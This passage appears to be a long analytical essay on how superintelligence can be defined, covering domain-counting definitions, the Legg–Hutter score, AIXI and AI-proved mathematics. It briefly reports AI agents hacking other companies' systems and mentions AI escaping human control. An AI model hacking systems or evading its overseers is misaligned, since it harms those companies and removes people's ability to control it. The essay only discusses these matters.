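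Existing lists differ widely in length. Psychological theories usually have about ten to twenty broad abilities, while the 2026 paper on jaggedness mentions a US government database with 232 work activities and a European one with about 14,000 skills. A machine allowed to fail 15% of a list could fail one of ten abilities, 34 of 232 activities or about 2,100 of 14,000 skills.

One reply is to fix the list of domains before testing any machine. Burnell and colleagues based theirs on research on human cognition, and they want private test questions and independent auditors. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also starts from a psychological theory of human abilities and converts test results into a score from 0% to 100%, where 100% means matching a well-educated adult. These precautions stop a company from tailoring the list to its own product, but they do not show that ten is the right number of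 domains or that each should count equally.

Another reply is to require that the system be better than humans in every domain, without exception. A system that fails at teaching would then not qualify, even if mathematics were split into six domains. Morris and colleagues propose a similar approach for showing that a system has *not* reached a given level. Testers look for tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot, and they may keep adding new ones. Merging domains could still hide a weakness, for instance if excellent writing made up for poor teaching in a single domain called "communication". A rule without exceptions would also disqualify a system for one trivial failure.

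### Domains "of interest"

The phrase "of interest" raises a different problem, because people decide what is interesting. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is itself a collection of specialised abilities, and that there is no reason to make human performance the reference point. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to important tasks, including tasks outside the human domain. But a task can only be important to someone, so this proposal still depends on human purposes.

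A list of tasks needs some filter. Multiplying two five-digit numbers and multiplying two six-digit numbers are separate tasks, and so on without end. Without a filter, anyone could fill most of the list with such tasks, and a calculator with a long enough display would pass nearly all of it. The main alternative to a filter is to average over all computable tasks, giving more weight to simpler ones.

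How much human purposes matter depends on what the definition is for. A government that wants to know whether a machine could replace its workers or defeat its army has good reason to list the things people care about. Such a list can still be too narrow. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by "economically valuable work", and Morris and colleagues reply that this may leave out artistic creativity and emotional intelligence. Lists of job skills also change as AI changes the jobs. If people gave up translating and dropped it from the list, a machine with superhuman skill at translation would beat humans in one fewer listed domain, even though it translated as well as before.

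### More than one scale

Some critics question the idea of being "more intelligent" at all. In his *Critique of Superintelligence*, James Fodor (2018) accused Bostrom of using "intelligence" in three senses: the full collection of human mental abilities, a single quantity like IQ, and skill at forecasting and finding ways to reach a goal. Fodor argued that Bostrom's conclusions depend on different senses. The conclusion that a machine could keep multiplying its own intelligence requires a single quantity, while the conclusion that it could hack, persuade and do research requires the full collection of abilities, which might have to improve separately. The writer Kevin Kelly went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), arguing that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore meaningless.

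A commenter on Fodor's essay replied that a machine could improve several abilities at once, and that a few features of the mind might account for nearly all human reasoning. That is possible, but the commenter's main example, one successful author and investor, is weak evidence.

The counting definition holds up better than the arguments that Fodor attacks, because it uses a separate scale for each domain. If a machine is ahead in every domain, it is ahead overall however the domains are weighted, so Kelly's conclusion does not follow. This defence is weaker if the machine trails in some domains, because the overall result can then depend on the weights. Suppose a machine leads by two standard deviations in 17 domains and trails by three standard deviations in three others. With equal weights, its average lead is (17 × 2 − 3 × 3) / 20 = 1.25. If the three weak domains get half of the total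 weight, the average is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5, which puts the machine behind people even though it still leads in 17 of the 20 domains.

### Dangerous systems that fail the test

A machine that doesn't outperform humans in almost every domain could still do enormous harm. Sotos argues that danger depends less on how intelligent a system is than on what it controls, such as weapons, laboratories or a police force. He points out that snakes have tiny brains yet bite five million people a year and kill a hundred thousand.

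Sotos's main example is Bostrom's scenario in which a superintelligence designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. He replies that malicious people could do the same with savant software. The person supplies everything the software lacks, so together they are at least as good as a human in every domain and superhuman in a few.

Sotos adds that savant software for biotechnology must appear before any superintelligence, since a superintelligence has to excel in "all domains of interest". But he drops the word "virtually" from the definition he quoted at the start, and the superintelligence in his own diagram fails in three domains, one of which could be biotechnology. Even without exceptions, a machine might become skilled at biotechnology at the same time as everything else. His broader point still holds, because savant software could be dangerous even if it didn't come first.

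The 2026 paper on jaggedness agrees that systems with some very strong abilities could transform society long before their weakest abilities are strong. It also offers some reassurance, since a very uneven system may depend on people to fill its gaps, which makes it less likely to escape their control. This helps against a machine that acts alone, but not against Sotos's malicious user. In *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump* (2026), Hindustan Times cites a Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which AI agents hacked into other companies' systems. An agent can do that without being better than people at teaching or negotiation.

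This objection is stronger against using the definition as a safety threshold than against the definition itself. AI companies' safety frameworks already include checks for individual dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, regardless of how the system performs in other domains.

### The wording of public documents

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Its introductory paragraph describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, uses "most cognitive tasks" instead and omits "significantly",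 so a machine could meet that definition by slightly outperforming humans on just over half of the tasks.

US President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Detailed reports of the one-page text, including IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* (2026), describe controls and audits for advanced AI models but mention no definition of the term. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* (2026), Trump separately ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their documents and gave his science and technology adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition.

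## One score over all computable tasks

Any list of domains reflects the interests of the people who wrote it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) tried to avoid using a list by testing an agent in every environment that a computer could simulate. They drew on the work of psychologists to define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned this definition into a formula that gives any agent, whether a person, a dog or a program, a single score between 0 and 1. A superintelligence would then be an agent that scores far higher than people do.

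### How the score works

In this model, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The reward measures how well the agent is doing, so an environment includes both a world and a goal.

In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses whether two tossed coins will show zero, one or two heads. The total reward in an environment may not exceed 1, so a correct guess could earn ½ in the first round, ¼ in the second, ⅛ in the third and so on. Fair coins show exactly one head half of the time. With these rewards, a player who always guesses "one" can therefore expect a total of 0.5, and a player who always guesses "two" can expect 0.25.

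The Legg–Hutter score is a weighted sum of such results over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | the agent |
| μ | an environment; the sum (Σ) includes every computable environment whose total reward is at most 1 |
| V(π, μ) | the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment |
| K(μ) | the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment |
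| 2^(−K(μ)) | the weight of that environment |
| Υ(π) | the agent's score |

Because the length of a program depends on the language, Legg and Hutter measure all programs on one universal Turing machine, the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has a small K, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of random digits usually has no description much shorter than itself.

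Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A 10-bit environment has a weight of about one thousandth, and a 20-bit environment about one millionth. Suppose the shortest program for a game of chess against a strong opponent has 1,000 bits. Playing that game perfectly would then add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score. Legg and Hutter therefore expected IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to score very low. They ranked it below a simple program that only keeps a table of which action has worked best after each observation, because that program can learn something useful in almost any environment.

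K measures how long the description is, not how hard the task is. An environment with very complicated rules is easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. A fairly short program can set a hard task, such as finding the key to an encrypted message.

### Why simple environments count for more

The environments cannot all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the sum would be infinite. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to the simple ones to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. The sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with 10, by the rule 2k, or with 58, by the rule 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48. Both rules fit, but 10 is the only correct answer on an intelligence test.

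Occam's razor can fail in a particular case. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn. Players who say yes get the note. By the 13th round, any sensible player says yes, but this time the questioner shoots them. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter still regard yes as the intelligent answer, given what the player knows. Their formula gives the same result, since a game with a special rule for round 13 needs a longer program than one without it and so has less weight.

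The economists Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, reject this use of the razor. They know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real, and they point out that simplicity and complexity coexist in nature, as when elementary particles combine into planets and galaxies. They also find the word "simplicity" vague.

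Part of the preference for environments with short descriptions is unavoidable. If the weights add up to no more than 1, fewer than 1,000 environments can have a weight above one thousandth, so any rule must give tiny weights to almost all environments with long descriptions. But many rules meet this condition, so the objection to choosing 2^(−K) in particular still stands.

### AIXI, the agent with the highest score

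Hutter had already defined the agent that gets the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, and initially gives each the weight 2^(−K). After every observation, it raises the weights of the hypotheses that predicted the observation well and lowers the others. It considers every possible sequence of future actions and observations, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. It explores if the information is likely to bring more reward later than it gives up now. As Genewein and colleagues explain, other agents can score higher than AIXI in individual environments, but none can get a higher weighted average across all of them.

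Nobody can build AIXI, because K is not computable. To be sure that a program is the shortest, one would have to run every shorter program and check that none does the same job. Some of those programs never stop, and no general procedure can identify which ones. Even if all the values of K were known, working through every possible future would take far too much computation.

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) describe the score as only asymptotically computable, which means that a program can keep improving its estimate, but no one can ever be certain how close that estimate is. In practice, testers could estimate the score from a finite sample by generating random programs, using each as an environment and combining the agent's results.

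A computable agent can still come as close to AIXI's score as one likes. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove this with an agent that looks up its actions in a table of whatever AIXI would do in the first k rounds. If k is large enough, the later rewards hardly matter. The proof shows that such a table exists but gives no practical way to fill it in. Legg and Hutter accept that an agent with a gigantic table would count as highly intelligent, since their score measures only results.

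### A toy ranking

A miniature version of the score has only three environments, whose shortest programs are one, two and three bits long.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ½ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 2 | ¼ | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | ⅛ | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **0.575** | **0.55** |

Agent A scores ½ × 0.9 + ¼ × 0.5 + ⅛ × 0 = 0.575, and agent B scores ½ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.6 + ⅛ × 0.8 = 0.55. A ranks higher, although B does better in two of the three environments and only B can do the third task at all. If A stood for people and B for a machine with an ability that people lack, the machine would rank below people on this score, but counting the domains in which each does better would put it ahead by two to one.

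The reference machine determines which task gets the most weight. This weakens one defence of the score, which could be that any single number has to trade some abilities against others and that A is much better at the task with the most weight. On another machine, the program for environment 3 might need only one bit and the program for environment 1 three bits. The weights would then be ⅛, ¼ and ½, and B would win by 0.625 to 0.2375. Even if the program for environment 3 were just one bit shorter than on the original machine and the others stayed the same, B would win by 0.65 to 0.575.

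### The choice of reference machine

The standard reply is that the choice hardly matters, because any universal machine can simulate any other using an interpreter, a fixed program that translates one machine's language into the other's. If the interpreter is c bits long, switching machines makes a description at most c bits longer. An extra hundred bits are negligible for a description of a million bits.

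They matter for the Legg–Hutter score because the environments with the shortest programs contribute the most. An extra c bits can divide an environment's weight by 2ᶜ, which is 1,024 for ten bits. In the toy ranking, two extra bits reduced a weight from ½ to ⅛. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that rankings can change with the machine, but expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

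Leike and Hutter later showed that, in the worst case, AIXI built for one reference machine scores close to zero when measured with another. They construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward for ever. Suppose the second machine gives this environment 99% of the weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99. The other environments keep 1% of their former weight, which is equivalent to making each of their programs only about seven bits longer.

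The same paper proves that any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing, scores almost at the top with some choice of reference machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that the score is "entirely subjective".

They regard the machines in their proofs as unnatural, so the result does not mean that an ordinary programming language would produce such absurd rankings. But defining a natural machine is difficult. One attempt was to find a stable average over all machines, based on how easily they simulate each other, but no such average exists. Another idea is to allow only machines for which a short interpreter is enough to translate to and from some standard machine, but this requires choosing the standard machine.

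### Unlimited time to think

The formula does not include the time an agent takes between actions, because the environment waits for the next one. A brain emulation running a million times faster than the original person would get the same score as that person, so Bostrom's speed superintelligence need not be superintelligent by this measure. An agent facing the encrypted message could try every key before its next action and collect the full reward, however long the search took.

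Legg and Hutter deliberately left time and memory out of their definition. They argued that if computing resources are always limited, the definition need not mention the limit. They also argued that if someone discovered a vastly more powerful way of computing, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They added that a rat with human abilities would not count as more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller.

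The rat example is a good argument against giving extra credit for a small brain, but a less convincing one for ignoring time. Legg and Hutter themselves wrote that intelligence seems to be the ability to learn and adapt as quickly as possible. Their score rewards quick learning, but it measures speed by the number of rounds an agent needs and ignores how long each round takes.

One repair is to subtract a penalty for the computation an agent uses. Suppose agent C scores 0.9 using 2⁴⁰ steps of computation, and agent D scores 0.8 using 2²⁰. If the penalty is 0.01 for each doubling, C's score falls to 0.5 and D's to 0.6. If it is 0.001, C scores higher, by 0.86 to 0.78. Someone has to choose the penalty, because the formula doesn't determine it. Legg and Hutter preferred to treat efficiency, or intelligence per unit of computation, as a separate goal.

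Because K is not computable, Legg and Hutter suggested two other ways for the score to measure environments, both of which take running time into account. One is Kt, a measure due to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, which adds the base-2 logarithm of a program's running time to its length. A 100-bit program that runs for 2⁵⁰ steps comes to 150, while a 120-bit program that produces the same output in 2²⁰ steps comes to 140. The other is the speed prior of the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which gives a low probability to anything that takes a long time to compute. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) shows that the speed prior is computable, but that the time needed grows too steeply for practical use.

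Neither replacement solves the problem of thinking time. Both give less weight to environments that are slow to simulate, but neither lowers the score of an agent that thinks slowly, even one that spends a century on every action.

José Hernández-Orallo used Kt complexity to grade the letter puzzles in his C-Test. The sequence a, d, g, j, which continues with m, has a complexity of 9, while a, a, z, c, y, e, x, which continues with g, has a complexity of 12. In 2007, Legg and Hutter knew of no other formal definition of intelligence that had produced a usable test, but they objected that the C-Test's puzzles do not respond to what the agent does.

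Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) then proposed an "anytime" test in *Measuring universal intelligence*. According to the technology magazine New Atlas, the test is meant for any subject, biological or not, at any level of intelligence or speed, and testers can interrupt it and resume it later.

Scoring agents by the hour instead of by the puzzle can reverse their ranking. Suppose one agent scores 0.9 per puzzle and takes five minutes on each, while another scores 0.6 and takes one minute. The first is ahead per puzzle, but in an hour it scores 10.8 and the second scores 36. A timed score would also give the million-fold emulation credit for its speed.

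The result then depends on when the test ends. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round with one that explores for 80 rounds, averaging 0.2, and averages 1.0 after that. After 100 rounds, the first leads 90 to 36. The second catches up at round 640, and after 1,000 rounds it leads 936 to 900.

### Where people would rank

Nobody knows what a human would score. Legg and Hutter expected people to spot the pattern and do well in extremely simple environments. They were less sure about complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses. They wondered whether some learning algorithms might score higher than people.

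Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, claimed that, by Legg's definition, AI may already have been more intelligent than any human for years. One person can learn only a small share of all tasks, whereas a computer can run many programs. By 2020, machines could translate between hundreds of languages, win most games, and produce art and poetry. He argued that a single agent combining all these programs would on average outperform any individual, though perhaps not humanity as a whole.

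Yampolskiy may be right, but this argument does not establish where people rank on the Legg–Hutter score, because a list of impressive skills is the wrong kind of evidence for it. He uses average performance over all possible problems and does not mention the weights. People value translation and poetry, but these tasks have long descriptions, so they would add almost nothing to the weighted sum. Very simple environments would largely decide the result, and people should do well in those. The combined agent was also hypothetical.

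Genewein and colleagues consider the more general objection that "all computable tasks" is too broad a standard for comparing machines with people. They reply that one could apply a hard or soft restriction to tasks of current and future human interest. They do not use the score literally.

The hard way to restrict the score to certain tasks is to delete all the others. They concede that this would invalidate many of the guarantees that AIXI is optimal. Those guarantees concern the average over all computable environments, and a specialised program may do better than AIXI on a narrower set.

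The soft way keeps every task but gives more weight to those that interest people. For example, half of the weight could go to such tasks, with the other half spread over all environments in the original proportions. Every environment would keep at least half its old weight, a reduction equivalent to adding at most one bit to the length of its shortest program. If AIXI used the new weights to plan, it would again have the highest score. But someone would first have to write a program that specifies which tasks interest people, and would face the same choices as someone listing domains.

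## Able to solve problems that humans cannot

A machine can have an ability that people lack and still rank below them on the Legg–Hutter score. Bostrom's concept of quality superintelligence emphasizes such abilities. He defined it as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". *Superintelligence 5* paraphrases this as a system that can do intellectual tasks that people in practice cannot, without necessarily being better or faster at the tasks people can do.

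The paraphrase leaves out the condition about speed. A machine that found proofs no mathematician would find, but needed a month to follow a simple conversation, would satisfy the paraphrase but not the definition. Neither version gives a way to recognise a difference in quality. Bostrom conceded that the idea was murky, because nobody has met a mind above the human range. He used two comparisons to explain it.

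### Other animals and missing faculties

Bostrom compared people with other animals, which have no complex structured language, make simple tools at most, and are poor at long-term planning and abstract reasoning. He attributed this gap to specific features of the human brain's architecture, arguing that neither slow thinking nor poor cooperation fully explains it. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do. Ants live in large, orderly societies, and chimpanzees and dolphins stay far behind people even after intensive training. A quality superintelligence would be at least as far above people as people are above elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

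Bostrom also compared people with each other. People with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, but are normal in most other ways. Some autistic people have great difficulty with social understanding but none in other areas. He inferred that such abilities depend on specialised circuits as well as general processing power. If one person can lack a faculty that most people have, everyone may lack faculties that some other mind could have, and that mind might not need more computing power than a human brain. He thought a new faculty as useful as language would make people superintelligent.

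A participant in *Superintelligence 5* describes one candidate, Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", a part of the mind specialised for understanding computer code. Recognising the objects in a room takes an enormous amount of computation, but it feels effortless because the brain has dedicated machinery for vision. Programmers have no such machinery for code and must reason through it slowly. With a codic cortex, they might notice a faulty loop as easily as they notice a missing chair leg.

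This ability would not make an entirely new kind of task possible. The same participant points out that programmers already have techniques for proving that code is correct, but usually find it less work to fix mistakes afterwards. For a very large program, however, the effort saved could determine whether anyone attempts a proof.

### Brains or inherited culture

Bostrom argued that many distinctively human abilities are highly developed even in small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers. He was answering the possible objection that our achievements come from society instead of the brain, since human civilisation depends on cooperation between millions of people.

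A comment in *Superintelligence 5*, from Katja Grace's reading group, questions this evidence. An isolated band still inherits knowledge from all the generations before it, so it might be as capable as it is even if people's only special talent were accumulating knowledge from one another. Bostrom similarly conceded in an endnote that such a band might use a language and tools that came from a much larger population.

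The objection is good. Suppose people were no better than chimpanzees at solving a new problem alone, but far better at copying solutions and teaching them to their children. A band of 30 would still have fire, bows and remedies for common illnesses. We therefore cannot tell from observing the band whether its members are good at solving problems or at learning from their ancestors.

But learning from others also requires a suitable brain. A chimpanzee that grows up among human trainers is exposed to human culture but learns very little of it. So Bostrom's conclusion that brain architecture matters still holds, although his evidence does not show which feature of the brain is responsible.

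The answer affects what we should expect of machines. If people owe most of their lead over chimpanzees to accumulated knowledge, a single machine with a somewhat better mind might not be far above people, but a million machines that shared everything they learned might be. The answer also affects Bostrom's standard, because he did not say whether a quality superintelligence has to match the gap between a chimpanzee and an educated adult or the much smaller gap between a chimpanzee and a person who grew up without language or teaching.

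People are not better than animals at everything. Yampolskiy notes that although animals cannot learn chess, people cannot learn to speak animal "languages". A mind could likewise be far more capable than ours in most respects and still lack an ability we have.

### Four meanings of "cannot"

The statement that humans cannot solve a problem can mean four things.

| Meaning | Example | Could a better mind succeed? |
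|---|---|---|
| No machine can solve it | determining, for every program, whether it will ever stop | no |
| It is computable, but would take anyone too long | finding a 256-bit key by trying every key | no, unless it found a shortcut |
| A machine could solve it in practice, but a human mind could not | learning to see through a scrambled optic nerve | yes |
| Nobody has solved it yet | an open problem in mathematics | unknown |

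A definition of superintelligence needs problems that a machine could solve in practice but a human mind could not. Problems that no machine can solve do not distinguish a superior mind from an ordinary one. An unsolved problem might belong in any of the other rows, or in none of them, because a person might soon solve it.

Bostrom accepted that a person with unlimited paper and time could in principle carry out any computation, but he cared about what a mind achieves with finite memory in a reasonable time. He wrote that someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to apply the rules of a Turing machine but presumably could not develop general relativity independently. A comment in *Superintelligence 5* points out that carrying out a procedure and working out which procedure to use are different abilities.

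### Tasks that no person could learn

Yampolskiy argues that human intelligence is not fully general, because some tasks are impossible for any person to learn efficiently. His examples include recovering a password from the sound of typing and judging from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. Specialised AI systems could already do both in 2020, so a machine need not be superintelligent to solve some problems that humans cannot.

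He also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun. About a million nerve fibres lead from each eye to the brain. Suppose a device scrambled them, always in the same random order, from infancy onwards. The visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring points, so LeCun was sure that nobody would learn to see as well as people normally do. The scrambling would not affect some learning programs, because they start with no assumptions about which inputs are neighbours.

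If LeCun is right, this is a difference in architecture, not speed, because running the same cortex a million times faster would not unscramble the signals. But the cortex in the example has no help. Engineers could record which fibres tend to be active together, work out the original order and build a second device to restore it.

Yampolskiy's proposed test for unlearnable tasks is less useful for this definition. He suggests estimating how quickly an average person can process the material, and showing that even a life of 120 years would be too short. Suppose a task requires ten billion examples. A person who processed one per second for 16 hours a day would need 475 years. An emulation of the same person running 10,000 times faster would finish in about 17 days. People don't live long enough to learn the task, but a faster human mind could learn it, so it does not require a mind of higher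 quality.

A participant in *Superintelligence 5* suggests another way to tell quality from speed. Greater speed gradually shortens every task, whereas better quality can suddenly make a task possible. The example is dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. A program that guarantees only 80% of the maximum may never find a division that reaches 85%, however fast it runs. If a programmer raises the guarantee to 86%, the program will always find one.

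Another participant notes, however, that extra speed can look like extra quality, because repeating an experiment more often can reduce errors. The program above might also reach 85% if it had time to try every possible division.

### Domains that look unpredictable

People also fail at some tasks because they cannot find a reliable pattern. In a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, experts forecast long-term political events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who study expert judgement, concluded that such forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. They asked how anyone could have forecast the twentieth century if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

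In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala argues that whether a domain is predictable depends partly on who is making the predictions. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork before modern meteorology gave forecasters useful signs to look for. AI systems might likewise master domains that are now too hard for people. Individual behaviour may be one such domain, since programs that analyse people's Facebook "likes" can describe their personalities slightly more accurately than their friends can.

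Sotala also suggests that people miss such patterns partly because their mental simulations are simple. According to Klein, these simulations usually include about three causes and six steps, possibly because working memory is small, while computer models can contain thousands of variables. But even a superintelligence could not make up for missing data. Forecasting further ahead may require exponentially more measurements, and small errors in them grow with time.

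The failure of human experts therefore does not show whether a better mind would do well. Tetlock's later work gives some reason for optimism, because the best amateur forecasters were more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead. That is a large improvement from people with ordinary human brains, but it is not evidence about forecasts for the next fifty years.

Yampolskiy goes further and claims that there are domains in which people could not meaningfully take part. Examples are hard to give because anyone who describes such a domain already understands something about it. Bostrom suggested that we might be unable even to formulate some of these problems, though he added that people have had little reason to list jobs that nobody can do. He expected such problems to have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone could check separately.

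An observer who understood nothing of a machine's work could not tell success from nonsense, but people can sometimes judge results without understanding the method. For example, if a machine correctly forecast a hundred election results ten years ahead, its record would be strong evidence of superior ability.

### Cognitive closure

Some philosophers have argued that there are truths the human mind can never understand. In a 1989 paper, Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts could never let it understand that theory. He argued that people are closed to the explanation of how the brain produces consciousness, much as a rat cannot grasp some facts that a monkey can. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Jerry Fodor argued more generally that for any mind with a definite structure, there are thoughts it cannot think. If they are right, a mind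 with a different structure could understand things that people never will.

The philosophers Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry reply that tools and collaboration let people grasp things that an unaided mind could not. They also distinguish between representing a correct theory and finding it intuitively satisfying. Physicists, for example, can write down and test a theory that nobody can picture.

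Yampolskiy quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who says that people are effectively unable to handle four or more dimensions. People cannot visualise a four-dimensional cube, but they can use Pythagoras' theorem to find its longest diagonal. If the sides have length 1, the diagonal is √(1² + 1² + 1² + 1²) = 2. Similarly, someone with amusia could identify a tune by comparing printed notes instead of listening.

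This reply shows that a mind may be able to solve a problem with tools that it could not solve unaided, but not that every problem can be solved this way, because a tool helps only those who can learn to use it. Giving a chimpanzee algebra would not help it find the diagonal, and people might likewise be unable to learn some notation that a machine would find easy. McGinn's example does not show that any problem is beyond people, because the lack of an explanation for consciousness is equally consistent with the problem being merely hard, and he has no independent way to show that people cannot solve it.

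Anyone who says that humans cannot solve a problem has to specify what help those humans may use. If they may use none, a pocket calculator already does things that almost nobody can. If they may use any tool, including an AI system, they can solve whatever the system can.

### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes between a system's direct reach, which is what it can do by itself now, and its indirect reach, which also includes what it can do by first building other systems. No person can play chess as well as the best programs, so play at that level is outside people's direct reach, but it is within their indirect reach because people wrote the programs.

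Bostrom argued that a speed, collective or quality superintelligence could eventually build either of the others, so all three have the same indirect reach. People also have this reach if they can eventually build some form of superintelligence.

Indirect reach weakens any definition based on which problems a mind can solve. If people build a quality superintelligence and it cures a disease that no researcher had been able to cure, then people have cured the disease indirectly. If indirect reach counts, no machine that people build can solve a problem that people cannot, and a quality superintelligence becomes impossible by definition.

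The definition must therefore refer to direct reach. Bostrom thought that the direct reaches of different forms of superintelligence were hard to compare and might have no definite order. A speed superintelligence would be best at tasks with many steps that must be done in order, and a collective superintelligence at tasks that can be divided into parts. A quality superintelligence might solve problems that neither could. He pointed out that one genius wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and doubted that an office building full of hack writers could produce anything as good. The example is suggestive, but literary merit is hard to measure, and he acknowledged that oral traditions with many contributors produced the Homeric epics.

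The limit of direct reach is also hard to define. In 1976 the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Most people would say that they solved the problem themselves. One reasonable rule is to count a program as a tool if it carries out a method that its user has chosen, and as another system if it finds the method. Under this rule, an AI system that is given only the statement of a problem and returns a proof is outside the user's direct reach.

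Even then, much of the difference between people and a superintelligence may be in how long each takes. Bostrom noted that any of the three superintelligences could build the others much sooner than people could build any of them. If people would need fifty years to build a machine that cures the disease and a superintelligence would need a week, both could cure it, but fifty years would be too late for most of the patients.

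### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers unusually clear tests, because a proof is either correct or not. In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. He expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, an internal OpenAI model found arrangements in May 2026 with n^(1+δ) such pairs, for a fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014. Nine mathematicians, including Sawin, checked the proof and published a companion paper.

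On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. The manuscripts claim progress on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company considered significant enough. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how hard it is to find approximate solutions, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that has been open since the 1940s.

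Many of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the previous ones. This makes a logical error very unlikely, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original question. If the formal statement includes an assumption that is never true, Lean will accept a proof that doesn't answer the original question.

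OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and affected two related papers. The company also revised 14 others. These 17 manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this is not an estimate of the error rate because it includes only problems found almost immediately. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half of the results had not been fully verified before publication.

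Independent checking will take much longer, since review of a typical proof takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. IBTimes Australia notes that an advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the results. In early October 2026, the unit distance proof was therefore much better evidence than most of the new manuscripts.

### Checking a proof and finding one

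If most of the proofs turn out to be correct, mathematicians could follow arguments that they had not found, as the nine who checked the unit distance proof did. That would be evidence against cognitive closure for those problems, because people can understand the answers, but it would not settle whether people could have found the answers themselves. Many students can follow a famous proof that they would never have discovered, and we readily say that the person who discovered it had an ability they lack.

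It is much harder to show that nobody would have found a proof. Fermat's Last Theorem remained unproved for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in 1994. If a machine had proved it in 1990, many people would have wrongly concluded that the theorem was beyond human ability. A problem may also remain open because it is obscure rather than hard. Leading mathematicians had worked on the unit distance problem for decades, so the machine's success there is stronger evidence than success on a question that only a few specialists had considered.

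A fairer test would keep the machine's proofs secret and give mathematicians the same problems, with an agreed time limit and set of tools. If the mathematicians solved most of the problems within ten years, the machine's advantage would seem to be speed. If they solved almost none, a difference in quality would be more plausible, though the machine might also have benefited from knowing the literature of every field.

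The test would also require the machine to have found its proofs without hidden help, because a proof that relies on unpublished human ideas is much weaker evidence that the machine can do what people cannot. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы* (2026), two mathematicians who had worked on the problem, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused the company of gaining access to their data and using their ideas. OpenAI denied the accusation.

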